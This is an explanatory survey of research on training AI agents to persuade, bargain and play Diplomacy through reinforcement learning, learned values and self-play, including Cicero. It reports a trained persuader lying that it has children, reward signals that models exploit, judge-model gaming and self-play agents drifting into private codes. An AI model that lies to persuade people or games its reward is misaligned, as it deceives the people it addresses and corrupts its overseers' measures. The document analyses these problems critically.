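Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, applied this approach to the 1,017 human charity conversations. They had a language model read each finished conversation and suggest what the persuader should have said instead, since mistakes are easier to spot after seeing the reply. A second model, trained on the human conversations, then wrote how the conversation might have continued. Models without this training made the listeners too agreeable. This process gave the researchers five times as much data, which they used to train a fairly small language model, LLaMA-7b.

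They then tested it on 15 people, who could give up to $2 to charity and keep the rest, and on donors simulated by GPT-3.5.

| Version | Average donation, people (standard deviation) | Average donation, simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning on the enlarged data | $0.57 (0.75) | $0.85 |
| Imitating the best quarter of the same data | $0.35 (0.52) | $0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 prompted to reason about strategy | $0.51 (0.40) | $0.40 |
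| GDP-Zero | $0.42 (0.45) | $0.35 |

In conversations with people, the trained program beat the best prompted one by six cents. If each version had 45 independent conversations, three per person, the margin of error would be about 25 cents. The comparison with imitation is a better test of the learned values because both versions used the same data, but the trained program's 22-cent lead there would have a margin of about 27 cents. The real margins may be wider, because the paper reports nine conversations per person, which at three per version would cover only three of the six versions in its results.

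The lead over prompting was much larger with simulated donors, at 45 cents. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of hostile and sceptical donors in the simulated group, whom their program handled best. In one sample conversation, the program tells a reluctant parent that it has children too. The researchers present this as a sign that it adapts its appeals to the listener, but it is also a lie, and the reward depended only on the donation, so it did not penalise lying.

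*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023) describes a program trained on conversations written entirely by GPT-3.5. Twelve people rated the program above GPT-3.5 at teaching (4.3 versus 3.4 out of 5) and at giving travel advice (4.1 versus 3.8), but neither task involved persuasion.

A program can also learn a value function without retraining the language model that writes the messages. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, trained a very small network on 2,500 charity appeals in which GPT-3.5 played both sides. Before each message, GPT-4 proposes a strategy and describes two good and two bad things that might follow. The network estimates the probability of each from the strategy and a summary of the conversation, and GPT-4 can then revise its strategy. In one example, GPT-4 planned to tell a sceptic about the charity's achievements.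 The network gave a 0.58 probability that the donor would remain unconvinced and 0.11 that the donor would become curious, so GPT-4 decided to offer financial reports instead.

Simulated donors gave this program $0.87 on average. They gave $0.74 to GDP-Zero with 30 simulations per message, and $0.54 to GPT-4 when it reasoned without the network. The program is also much faster than search. In an online shopping task, it took 5 seconds per decision while a search-based method took 46.

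However, when the network gave only a single probability of success, as AlphaGo's value function does, the average donation was $0.53, no better than without the network. GPT-4 apparently needed information about what might go wrong, not just how well it was doing. Hong, Dragan and Levine did not test a version in which GPT-4 listed the possible futures and estimated their probabilities itself, so the learned probabilities may not have been necessary.

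### Training a small planner

Another approach trains a program to choose only the dialogue act, such as proposing a price. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such planner, PPDPP, in which a small language model picks the act and ChatGPT writes the message. During training, a second copy of ChatGPT plays the other person. A third judges the conversation ten times after each turn, and the average of its answers determines whether the goal has been reached and sets the final reward. Each earlier turn gets a reward of −0.1, so the planner learns to finish quickly but receives no other feedback before the end.

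In haggling, a planner trained only to imitate human buyers closed 66% of deals, and the buyer's share of the gap between the two target prices averaged 23%, counting failed deals as zero. After reinforcement learning, the planner bargained harder. It closed slightly fewer deals, 61%, but the buyer's average share rose to 34%. Among closed deals alone, the share rose from about 34% to 55%. Skipping the imitation stage made almost no difference to the final result.

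PPDPP learns which act to choose but does not estimate how the conversation is going. DialogXpert, a later planner, has a language model suggest several acts and uses a learned value function to choose among them. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both planners with a much newer model, GPT-5.5, writing the messages. In charity appeals, 43% of simulated listeners made a lasting commitment to donate when PPDPP chose the acts, compared with 45% for DialogXpert and 45% for GPT-5.5 with no planner. In haggling, PPDPP scored 0.489, DialogXpert 0.473 and GPT-5.5 alone 0.484. In the 2023 tests, PPDPP had more than doubled the price share of ChatGPT alone. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different simulated people, but a small planner may add little to a strong language model.

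A planner that only chooses strategies also can't learn from the wording. Ma and colleagues therefore trained one model, Qwen3-14B, to choose the strategy and write the message, and gave it separate credit for each. Suppose a conversation is worth 0.4 before the next message, a credibility appeal is worth 0.5 on average, and one particular credibility appeal leads to a result of 0.3. The strategy gets +0.1 and the wording −0.2. To estimate these values, the program returns to a saved point in a conversation and tries two strategies there, each in two wordings, which requires a simulated listener because a real one can't be reset.

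The simulated listener keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and rules limit how a message can change them. Training raised the number of simulated listeners who committed to donate from 42 to 46 out of 100, and the haggling score from 0.440 to 0.491. Training without separate credit for strategy and wording lowered the number of donors to 38 and the haggling score to 0.389. Training without giving the value function the listener's recorded state produced 44 donors and a haggling score of 0.477. A difference of a few listeners in 100 could easily be chance, although results on a third task, emotional support, followed the same pattern.

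### Rewarding changes in the listener's belief

If a language model plays the listener, a program can measure the listener's reaction after every message. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used these measurements in a training method called PROBE-RPO. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a larger one, Qwen3-14B, in scenarios from medicine, finance, work, education and personal life. Each simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings.

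After each reply, the program makes a copy of the conversation and asks the listener model three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The program doesn't use a written answer. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and subtracts one from the other:

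*s* = *p*(Yes) − *p*(No)

The result lies between −1 and +1. The program then discards the copy, so the questions do not affect the conversation. The average of the three scores is the listener's measured belief, *B*, and the process reward for turn *t* is half the change in it:

*rₜ* = (*Bₜ* − *Bₜ₋₁*) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager tries to persuade a senior scientist to check a result before publishing it. The scientist dislikes being pressured.

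| Persuader's message | Understands my worries | Is persuasive | I am more open | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what is behind the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Presents the check as a way to gain credibility | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | +0.01 |
| Offers a 30-day plan without forms or committees | +0.99 | −0.64 | +1.00 | +0.72 |
| Lets the scientist set the terms | +0.91 | +0.91 | +1.00 | +0.24 |
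| Calls it a shared choice, and the scientist accepts | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.03 |

The third message raises the average from −0.98 to +0.45, a change of 1.43, and half of that is 0.72. Such jumps are typical because about 83% of the scores were above 0.95 or below −0.95. The chances in the earlier example changed more gradually.

Training also uses an outcome reward of +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds between −2 and +2 for the quality of the persuader's strategy. The program tries each scenario four times and compares the attempts, as in GRPO. Each message in attempt *i* then receives the advantage

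*A*(*i*, *t*) = *A*ᵒᵘᵗ(*i*) + the sum, from turn *t* to the end, of (*λr* − *μ*)

where *A*ᵒᵘᵗ(*i*) compares the attempt's outcome with the others', *λ* sets the weight of the process reward, and *μ* is the average weighted process reward per turn across the four attempts. A message therefore gets credit for its own effect on belief and for the changes that follow it.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained persuader on 120 new scenarios, with these results:

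| Persuader | Accepted | Accepted with a condition | No decision | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE-RPO (*λ* = 0.5) | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Outcome reward and judge's score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Outcome reward only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Process reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, not trained for the task | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
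| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |

PROBE-RPO did 16.7 percentage points better than the best version trained without process rewards, mostly because fewer conversations ended undecided. This is partly because GRPO learns nothing from tied outcomes alone. Outcomes tied in 21% of the groups of four when training used only the outcome reward and the judge's score. With process rewards, they tied in 10% of groups, and the program could still learn from most of those.

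Process rewards clearly sped up learning, but the version without them might have caught up if trained for longer. It improved from 21.7% acceptance at training step 60 to 35.8% at step 80, the last point at which Liu and colleagues tested it. PROBE-RPO was at 52.5% at step 60 and 50.8% at step 70. Liu and colleagues also did only one training run at each weight, and they compared the best checkpoint from each run, chosen by its score on the test scenarios.

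Giving belief more weight made the program worse. With *λ* = 1, the best acceptance rate was 30%, although the listeners' final measured belief was as high as with *λ* = 0.5. The acceptance rate in training kept rising while the rate on the test scenarios fell from 25% to 17.5%. A possible explanation comes from an analysis of 5,108 messages, in which open questions about the listener's concerns earned the highest process rewards but had no clear link to acceptance, while spelling out who would do what, and when, earned the lowest process rewards but had the strongest link to acceptance. A program that learns only to raise measured belief may therefore become good at making the listener feel understood without persuading them to accept.

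### What does the learned value measure?

A learned value estimate might reflect how persuadable people are, but it might also reflect the biases of a simulated listener or a judge model.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard it is to predict people's behaviour. Its program chooses among 27 strategies using the conversation so far and an 81-number estimate of the listener's personality, which it updates each turn. It then usually sends a message of the chosen type taken from the human charity conversations. Three small networks are trained to predict whether the listener will agree to donate, how much they will give, and whether they will change their mind. The program's reward is 0.4 times the predicted agreement plus 0.4 times the predicted donation, minus 0.2 times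 the predicted change of mind.

In cross-validation, these networks explained only 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind. Some of the error is unavoidable, since a donation also depends on the donor's generosity and finances. But a program trained on such weak predictions may learn little about what persuades people. Zeng and colleagues found that using the personality estimate generally increased the rewards and that the penalty reduced changes of mind. However, they measured both effects with the same three networks, in 240 conversations per version with a simulated listener, so it's unclear whether real donors would give more or keep their promises.

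The results also clearly depend on which model simulates the listener. PROBE-RPO was trained against Qwen3-14B, but on 60 of the test scenarios it also persuaded GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, well above the untrained persuaders, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But the kind of listener that was hardest to persuade varied from model to model. Among listeners with mixed feelings, 12.5% accepted when simulated by Qwen, compared with 62.5% when simulated by GPT. Among those who saw the proposal as a threat to their identity, 65% accepted with Qwen and 30% with Claude. Liu and colleagues did not test the version without process rewards on GPT or Claude, so it is unknown whether the advantage of rewarding belief carries over to them.

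Some of the simulated listeners' habits come from their designers. Liu and colleagues' listeners must state their concerns plainly and accept once the persuader has resolved them all, which many people don't do. In Ma and colleagues' simulator, a message that only asks for information can't change the listener's beliefs, but such questions earned the highest process rewards in PROBE-RPO. Programs trained in these two simulators would therefore learn different things about asking questions.

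The same model often serves as both listener and judge, which makes it hard to separate the judge's preferences from these habits. Qwen3-14B had both roles in PROBE-RPO's training, as did a DeepSeek model in Ma and colleagues' tests. PROBE-RPO's rewards also do not measure whether the persuader's claims are true. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about whether the listener feels pressured, which would penalize some manipulation, but they did not use one.

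Of these studies, only the 2024 one by Hong and colleagues tested persuasion on people, and it had 15 participants. In the studies of PPDPP and of separate credit for strategy and wording, people only compared finished conversations or replies. Five graduate students rated Ma and colleagues' program more persuasive in charity appeals than three versions of GPT-5.5, but nobody had asked the students for money. The value-function study by Hong, Dragan and Levine, the personality study and PROBE-RPO used only simulated listeners.

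## Does self-play work when the moves are words?

The programs described so far planned or trained against a simulated listener that did not improve as they did. AlphaZero had a better opponent, a copy of itself that improved whenever it did. A language model can also play both sides of a conversation, so in principle it could learn to persuade or bargain without human data or a separately built listener. Whether this works depends largely on what kind of game the conversation is.

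### Why self-play is safe in chess

In a two-player *zero-sum* game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose self-play settles on an equilibrium in which the first player gains *v* points on average. The second player then loses *v* on average and can't reduce that loss by playing differently. The first player's strategy therefore gains at least *v* on average against any opponent, including those not seen in training. If the players swap sides equally often, a player who uses the equilibrium strategy for each side can't lose on average.

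It also doesn't matter which equilibrium the copies find. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) explains that every equilibrium of such a game consists of strategies that do as well as possible against the worst-case opponent, so they all offer the same protection.

Fully rational players gain nothing by communicating in a two-player zero-sum game, according to an older economics result cited in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024). If believing a message helped the sender, it would hurt the listener, who would do better to ignore it. Persuasion matters when the two sides' interests partly coincide or when the listener makes mistakes. Self-play's guarantee doesn't apply in the first case, and in the second it ensures only that the program won't lose, not that it will find the listener's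 mistakes.

### When copies agree on the wrong thing

The ultimatum game shows what can go wrong in a *mixed-motive* game, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. A proposer has 10 points and offers a whole number of them to a responder. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, but if the responder refuses, both get nothing.

When a program plays this game against itself, the responder always earns more by accepting than by refusing, so it learns to accept anything. The proposer then learns to offer 1. But people often turn down offers they find insulting. Suppose, for illustration, that people accept an offer of 1 with probability 0.3 and an offer of 4 with probability 0.95. The proposer would average 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points by offering 1 and 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 by offering 4. The self-trained proposer would therefore earn less than half of what it could,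 and more self-play wouldn't help, because its copy never refuses.

The game also has other equilibria. If the responder refuses anything below 4 and the proposer offers exactly 4, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If a proposer trained in the first equilibrium played a responder trained in the second, both would get nothing.

Many of these choices are conventions. *Learning Existing Social Conventions* gives the example of self-driving cars that train together in a virtual environment and learn not to crash into each other, but drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other a limited number of hints. Copies of an agent that train together develop specialised conventions for what a hint means, and new partners don't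 know them. The remedy uses the game's symmetries to discourage arbitrary conventions, such as those that depend on one particular colour when the colours are interchangeable. In preliminary tests, agents trained this way scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play agents did. Conversation has few such exact symmetries, so it's unclear how to apply this remedy to persuasion.

### DORA learns Diplomacy without human examples

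In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They all give orders to their units at the same time, and an attack usually needs support from another unit, often another player's. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play the version without messages, using only self-play.

A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, so DORA uses a policy network to propose a manageable set and a value network to score the position after each. It calculates an approximate equilibrium among the proposed moves and trains both networks towards the result. To find moves the policy network would miss, it also randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps any change that does better against the current equilibrium.

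Bakhtin and colleagues first tested this on a two-player, zero-sum variant, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% over 26 games with top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time. Although DORA was better than the best people, it was still far from an equilibrium, so it lacked the protection that an exact one gives.

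In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the others would score 14.3%, or one seventh.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet, an earlier agent trained on human games | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot, a stronger agent that adds search to human data | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% and 3.2% (each run in turn) |
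| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well among the weaker human-trained agents but slightly worse than average among the stronger ones. Other agents did terribly among copies of DORA, and so did a DORA from another training run. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the rule that a supporting order must match the attack exactly. Players who always attack from the north and players who always attack from the south can each do well among themselves, but they can't support each other's attacks.

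The agent that started from human play used the same kind of self-play, but chose only among moves proposed by a network trained on human games. It beat SearchBot easily, so self-play can help a great deal once human data has supplied the conventions. Later agents, including Cicero, stayed closer to human play with a method called piKL. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) combines piKL with self-play training. DORA's seven-player tests included no people and allowed no talking. Talking adds many more conventions that copies of an agent could settle on.

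### How words lose their meaning

When an agent trains only to complete a task, its language can slowly lose its ordinary grammar and meaning. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) calls this *language drift*. Suppose two copies of the agent haggle over a bicycle, and the seller happens to write "lovely weather" in several games just before dropping its price. If the buyer learns to wait for those words, and the two reach deals faster as a result, training reinforces both habits. "Lovely weather" now means "I will go lower" to the copies, but a human buyer would take it as small talk.

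Self-play is especially prone to developing a private code because the listener learns it along with the speaker. With a human listener, a message that only a copy of the speaker understands would usually fail and earn less reward.

The usual remedy is to penalise departures from human-like text. If π(*m*) is the probability that the model in training gives to a message *m*, and π₀(*m*) is the probability under a reference model trained on human text, the reward becomes

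*R*(*m*) − β log(π(*m*) / π₀(*m*))

where *R* is the reward for winning and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call this a KL penalty. The best policy under this rule uses each message in proportion to π₀(*m*) × *e*^(*R*(*m*)/β).

For example, suppose the model can send an ordinary message that wins half the time or a strange one that always wins, and the reference model chooses the strange one 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained model sends the strange message 60% of the time and wins 80% of its games. With β = 0.5, it sends the strange message 3% of the time and wins 51%. The larger penalty keeps the language ordinary, but the model wins less often.

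Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a general version of this trade-off. Training on outcomes alone, unlike training to imitate examples, allows unlimited drift, and any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They also trained three small models on school mathematics problems. In two of them, training on outcomes made the written reasoning harder for other models to follow than training on examples did, and each run drifted differently. The third could already solve many of the problems and hardly drifted. These results are about a model's reasoning, which no listener has to understand, so they don't show how far messages to a partner would drift.

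A KL penalty also can't guarantee that words keep their meaning, because "Lovely weather" is still good English even if the copies in self-play use it to mean something else. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that rewarding text for being likely under a language model reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning.

### Language models that play themselves

Three recent studies trained language models through self-play, but none measured whether the trained model could persuade people. Their evidence comes from reasoning tests, games against other language models, and scores from a judge model.

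In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a simple trading game. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, with no KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Because some roles have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, SPIRAL subtracts the running average for that role in that game from each result. If the first player averages +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

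The main result was better reasoning. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science. Training it to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. A model that had already been through reasoning training gained only 1.4 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models in games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The game closest to persuasion is Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to talk the other into choosing the false statement from a pair.

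| Model | Trading game | Truth and Deception | Average of six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 15.6% | 49.6% | 18.7% |
| Self-play on tic-tac-toe only | 30.5% | 79.9% | 52.9% |
| Self-play on the trading game only | 39.1% | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| Self-play on all three games | 33.2% | 84.0% | 59.5% |
| Standard instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 46.2% | 75.5% | 57.6% |

The model trained on all three games gained 34 points in Truth and Deception, but most of that improvement probably came from something more general than skill at persuasion, such as following the rules or thinking before answering. A model that had only played tic-tac-toe gained 30 points, and tic-tac-toe can't teach anyone to mislead people. The standard instruction-tuned model was also better at trading than any of the self-play models.

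*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SPIRAL, like other self-play systems of its time, used games with only two players and no hidden teams. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe OMAR, in which one model plays every participant in a conversation, however many there are. They trained it on SOTOPIA, a collection of role-play scenarios in which each character has a private goal. At the end of each conversation, GPT-5 scored every character on seven criteria, including whether they achieved their goal and how the conversation affected the relationship, and the total was the reward.

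Jiang and colleagues then had the trained model hold 100 conversations with its untrained version. The trained model scored moderately higher on the criteria used in training than the untrained model or a model trained by an earlier method. The improvement was larger on new criteria, which included persuasion skill, empathy and willingness to compromise. However, a version of GPT-5 also gave these scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 rates highly. In one example, a character persuades a friend to have fried chicken tonight by promising to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so the reward can't depend on whether the character keeps the promise.

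OMAR also learned Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a team of werewolves and the others try to vote them out. Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%, apparently against villagers played by the untrained model. Because one team always wins, a player can earn a reward even when everyone talks nonsense. GPT-5 checked every message and denied credit for a win to any that sounded unnatural, mixed languages or repeated the game's instructions. Without this filter and other safeguards, training failed. The filter prevents the more obvious kinds of drift, but it doesn't test whether a message is true.

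### When self-play stops improving

Self-play can also stall when the copies of the model become too predictable. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a trading game with five resources. Its reward in self-play rose while its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell. By then, nearly every game between the copies ended the same way, and a model can't learn from identical results, just as it can't learn from tied attempts in GRPO.

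Their method, called dual-scale evolutionary policy training (DEPT), detects this and makes rare results count for more. It measures the variety of outcomes as

*H* = −(Σ *p* log *p*) / log 3

where the *p*s are the shares of wins, draws and losses. *H* is 1 when the three are equally common and about 0.1 when 98% of games are draws and the rest are split evenly. DEPT also compares a fast-moving average of recent rewards with a slow one. When the two averages are close and *H* is low, it concludes that training has stalled. It then compares the common result with the highest value the fast average has ever had, and rare results with the lowest.

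Suppose those extremes are +0.4 and −0.4, both averages are now 0, and 98% of games are draws. DEPT applies about 95% of its full correction, so a draw counts as −0.38 instead of 0, a rare win as +1.38 instead of +1, and a rare loss as −0.62 instead of −1. This pushes the model away from whatever produces the draws.

This clearly helped in the trading game. The table shows win rates for a model with 4 billion parameters.

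| Training method | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 22.0% | 20.4% |
| SPIRAL | 15.1% | 20.6% | 14.8% |
| DEPT | 17.8% | 36.5% | 43.7% |

Against GPT-5.1, though, DEPT's lead over GRPO was only 2.6 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points if the 768 games per method were independent. DEPT also led the other methods on average in a game about dividing two dollars, and in Don't Say It, where each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. But in a shorter version of the trading game, where the values of the resources changed every time, its average win rate fell from 32% to 15%, about the same as GRPO's. DEPT had apparently learned more about the usual values than about how to negotiate.

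SPIRAL and DEPT turn bargaining into a zero-sum contest by rewarding whichever player gets more. That suits self-play, but it changes what the model learns. In the two-dollar game, accepting 90 cents counts as a loss, while stalling until time runs out counts as a draw. By the same scoring, a responder in the ultimatum game should refuse an offer of 4 points out of 10, even though refusing leaves both players with nothing. Liao and colleagues did test self-trained models on people, in the bargaining game Deal or No Deal. They found that scores rose when the players' interests at least partly coincided, mainly because more games ended in agreement. Strictly competitive training brought no improvement outside self-play.

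## Did Cicero win at Diplomacy by planning or by persuading?

Cicero, a program that Meta announced in November 2022, practised its moves through self-play and learned its language from people. It scored, on average, more than twice as much as its human opponents in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. The result may be evidence that Cicero had learned to persuade, because Diplomacy depends heavily on negotiation, but a player can also win by making better moves.

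Seven players each control a European power, starting in 1901. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain a supply centre, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Powers start with three or four centres, and each centre allows its owner to maintain one army or fleet. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across the sea.

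An attack often needs another player's support, because equal strength leads to a standoff. So players make deals privately in pairs before each turn, but they do not have to keep them.

Most games end without an outright winner. In Cicero's league, players then split the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held. If the final counts are 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2, the squares add up to 300, and the leader's 144 earns 48% of the points for 35% of the centres. The average score is 14.3%, as in DORA's tests.

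### From a plan to a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains how Cicero decided what to write. First, a model trained on human games estimated how likely each player was to give various sets of orders, based on the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusted these predictions to allow for what each player stood to gain, and Cicero looked for its own best orders in response.

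Other players' messages could therefore change Cicero's plans. In one test position, Cicero was playing France and had offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English withdrawal at 85% and pulled back too. When England replied angrily, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacked. In a third reply, England accepted the truce on condition that Cicero also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

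Cicero then turned the plan into an *intent*, meaning the orders it planned to give and the orders it would seek from the recipient. For the recipient, it chose the orders that would help Cicero most, from those that the recipient was reasonably likely to give and that a person might plausibly propose. Planning therefore determined what Cicero asked for, which is part of persuasion, but not how it argued for it.

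A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the message. Meta had trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games, and had labelled each message with the orders it seemed to be about. The model learned to write what people tend to write when they have particular orders in mind. If the intent was for Cicero to take Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

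Several filters then checked the message. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and rejected about half of what the model wrote in tournament games. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. Without these filters, Cicero would probably have lost allies, because the model often made errors and one absurd message can make a human partner stop cooperating.

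### How piKL weighs habit against gain

DORA had learned conventions that other players didn't share. Predicting that people will simply repeat what others have done also has drawbacks, because an imitation model makes mistakes and can't tell when a player has an unusually good move available. piKL combines the two approaches. The probability of a move *a* is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where τ(*a*) is the probability that a human player would choose the move, according to the imitation model, and *Q*(*a*) is the move's expected value. The number λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habits. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program still has to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

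Suppose a player has two moves. People choose the first, worth 0, 80% of the time and the second, worth 1, 20% of the time. With λ = 1, the first move has a weight of 0.8 × *e*⁰ = 0.8 and the second has a weight of 0.2 × *e*¹ ≈ 0.54, so the probability of the second is 0.54/1.34, or about 0.40. With λ = 0.25, the second move's weight is 0.2 × *e*⁴ ≈ 10.9 and its probability is 0.93. With a very large λ, its probability would stay at about 0.20. The KL penalty that keeps self-play messages close to human text leads to a formula of the same form.

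In a real game, the value of a move depends on what the other players do, so piKL has to repeat the calculation. In each round, every player responds to the average of the others' policies so far. Cicero ran 256 rounds separately for each of its six opponents, because its private conversation with each one contained different information. It also varied λ between rounds, from 0.001 to 0.3, because there was no way to know how closely an opponent would stick to habit.

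When Cicero chose its own orders, it gave very little weight to how people usually play. It maximised its expected share of the points plus 0.003 times the logarithm of τ(*a*), the probability that a person would choose move *a*. It would therefore prefer a move that people choose 100 times less often than another if that move raised its expected share by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

The values came from self-play in which the copies never exchanged messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. piKL kept this self-play close to human moves. The imitation model was trained on human games that included negotiation, so it had learned some of negotiation's effects, such as which players tend to attack together. But the value function did not take messages as input, and no part of the self-play rewarded Cicero for persuading anyone.

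### How far did Cicero plan its words?

Cicero searched over orders on the board, and its language model then wrote the messages, whereas GDP-Zero, the planner for charity appeals, searched over types of message. But Cicero also scored some messages for their expected effect, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

The language model wrote eight versions of a message. For each one, Cicero predicted what the recipient would do after reading it, then calculated how well its own planned orders would turn out. It used these results only when the best and worst versions differed in expected score by at least 0.7 percentage points or a factor of 1.1. In those cases, it discarded the three worst versions and chose at random from the other five. Meta set the thresholds so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

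This process is closer to proofreading than to planning a conversation. It mainly stopped Cicero from revealing an attack to its victim, and Meta chose not to send the top-scoring version every time. When Diplomacy experts had a preference between a message the filter had kept and one it had discarded, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which suggests a modest benefit.

The scores also covered only the recipient's orders for the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It couldn't, for example, decide to help Italy now so that Italy would trust it three turns later. It may still have earned that kind of trust, because its language model imitated people who knew how to build alliances.

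### Better moves or better messages?

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes. The players didn't know which games included an AI, and no messages during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

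The league result doesn't show whether Cicero won by planning or by persuading, because Meta didn't enter a version that sent no messages. Bakhtin and colleagues did compare versions of Cicero in simulated games, playing each against six copies of an agent that imitated human orders and messages. Cicero scored 32.0%. When they replaced its self-play value function with one learned only from human games, the score fell to 25.8%, so better planning helped.

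Silent agents did badly in these games, even when they chose excellent moves. However, the imitation agents responded mainly to the number of messages they received. They had learned from human games that friendly chat usually comes from friendly players, so any agent that sent many messages could exploit them. Against six copies of Cicero, sending more messages made almost no difference.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero's communication more directly, first with 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, four copies were silent and three could communicate by writing freely, by sending only messages about moves, or by sending random messages from old games. Copies that sent only messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, with a 95% interval from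 −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres.

USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) takes this result as a sign that negotiation contributes little to Cicero's success. The 180 games don't support so broad a conclusion, because no people played in them. Copies of Cicero are hard to influence with words, and people may respond to good messages in ways that Cicero does not.

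Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with people, who played for more than 200 hours in total. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if every player had been equally good. It averaged more centres than people did with every power, but the gap ranged from small for Italy (4.1 versus 3.9) to large for Austria (7.9 versus 1.0).

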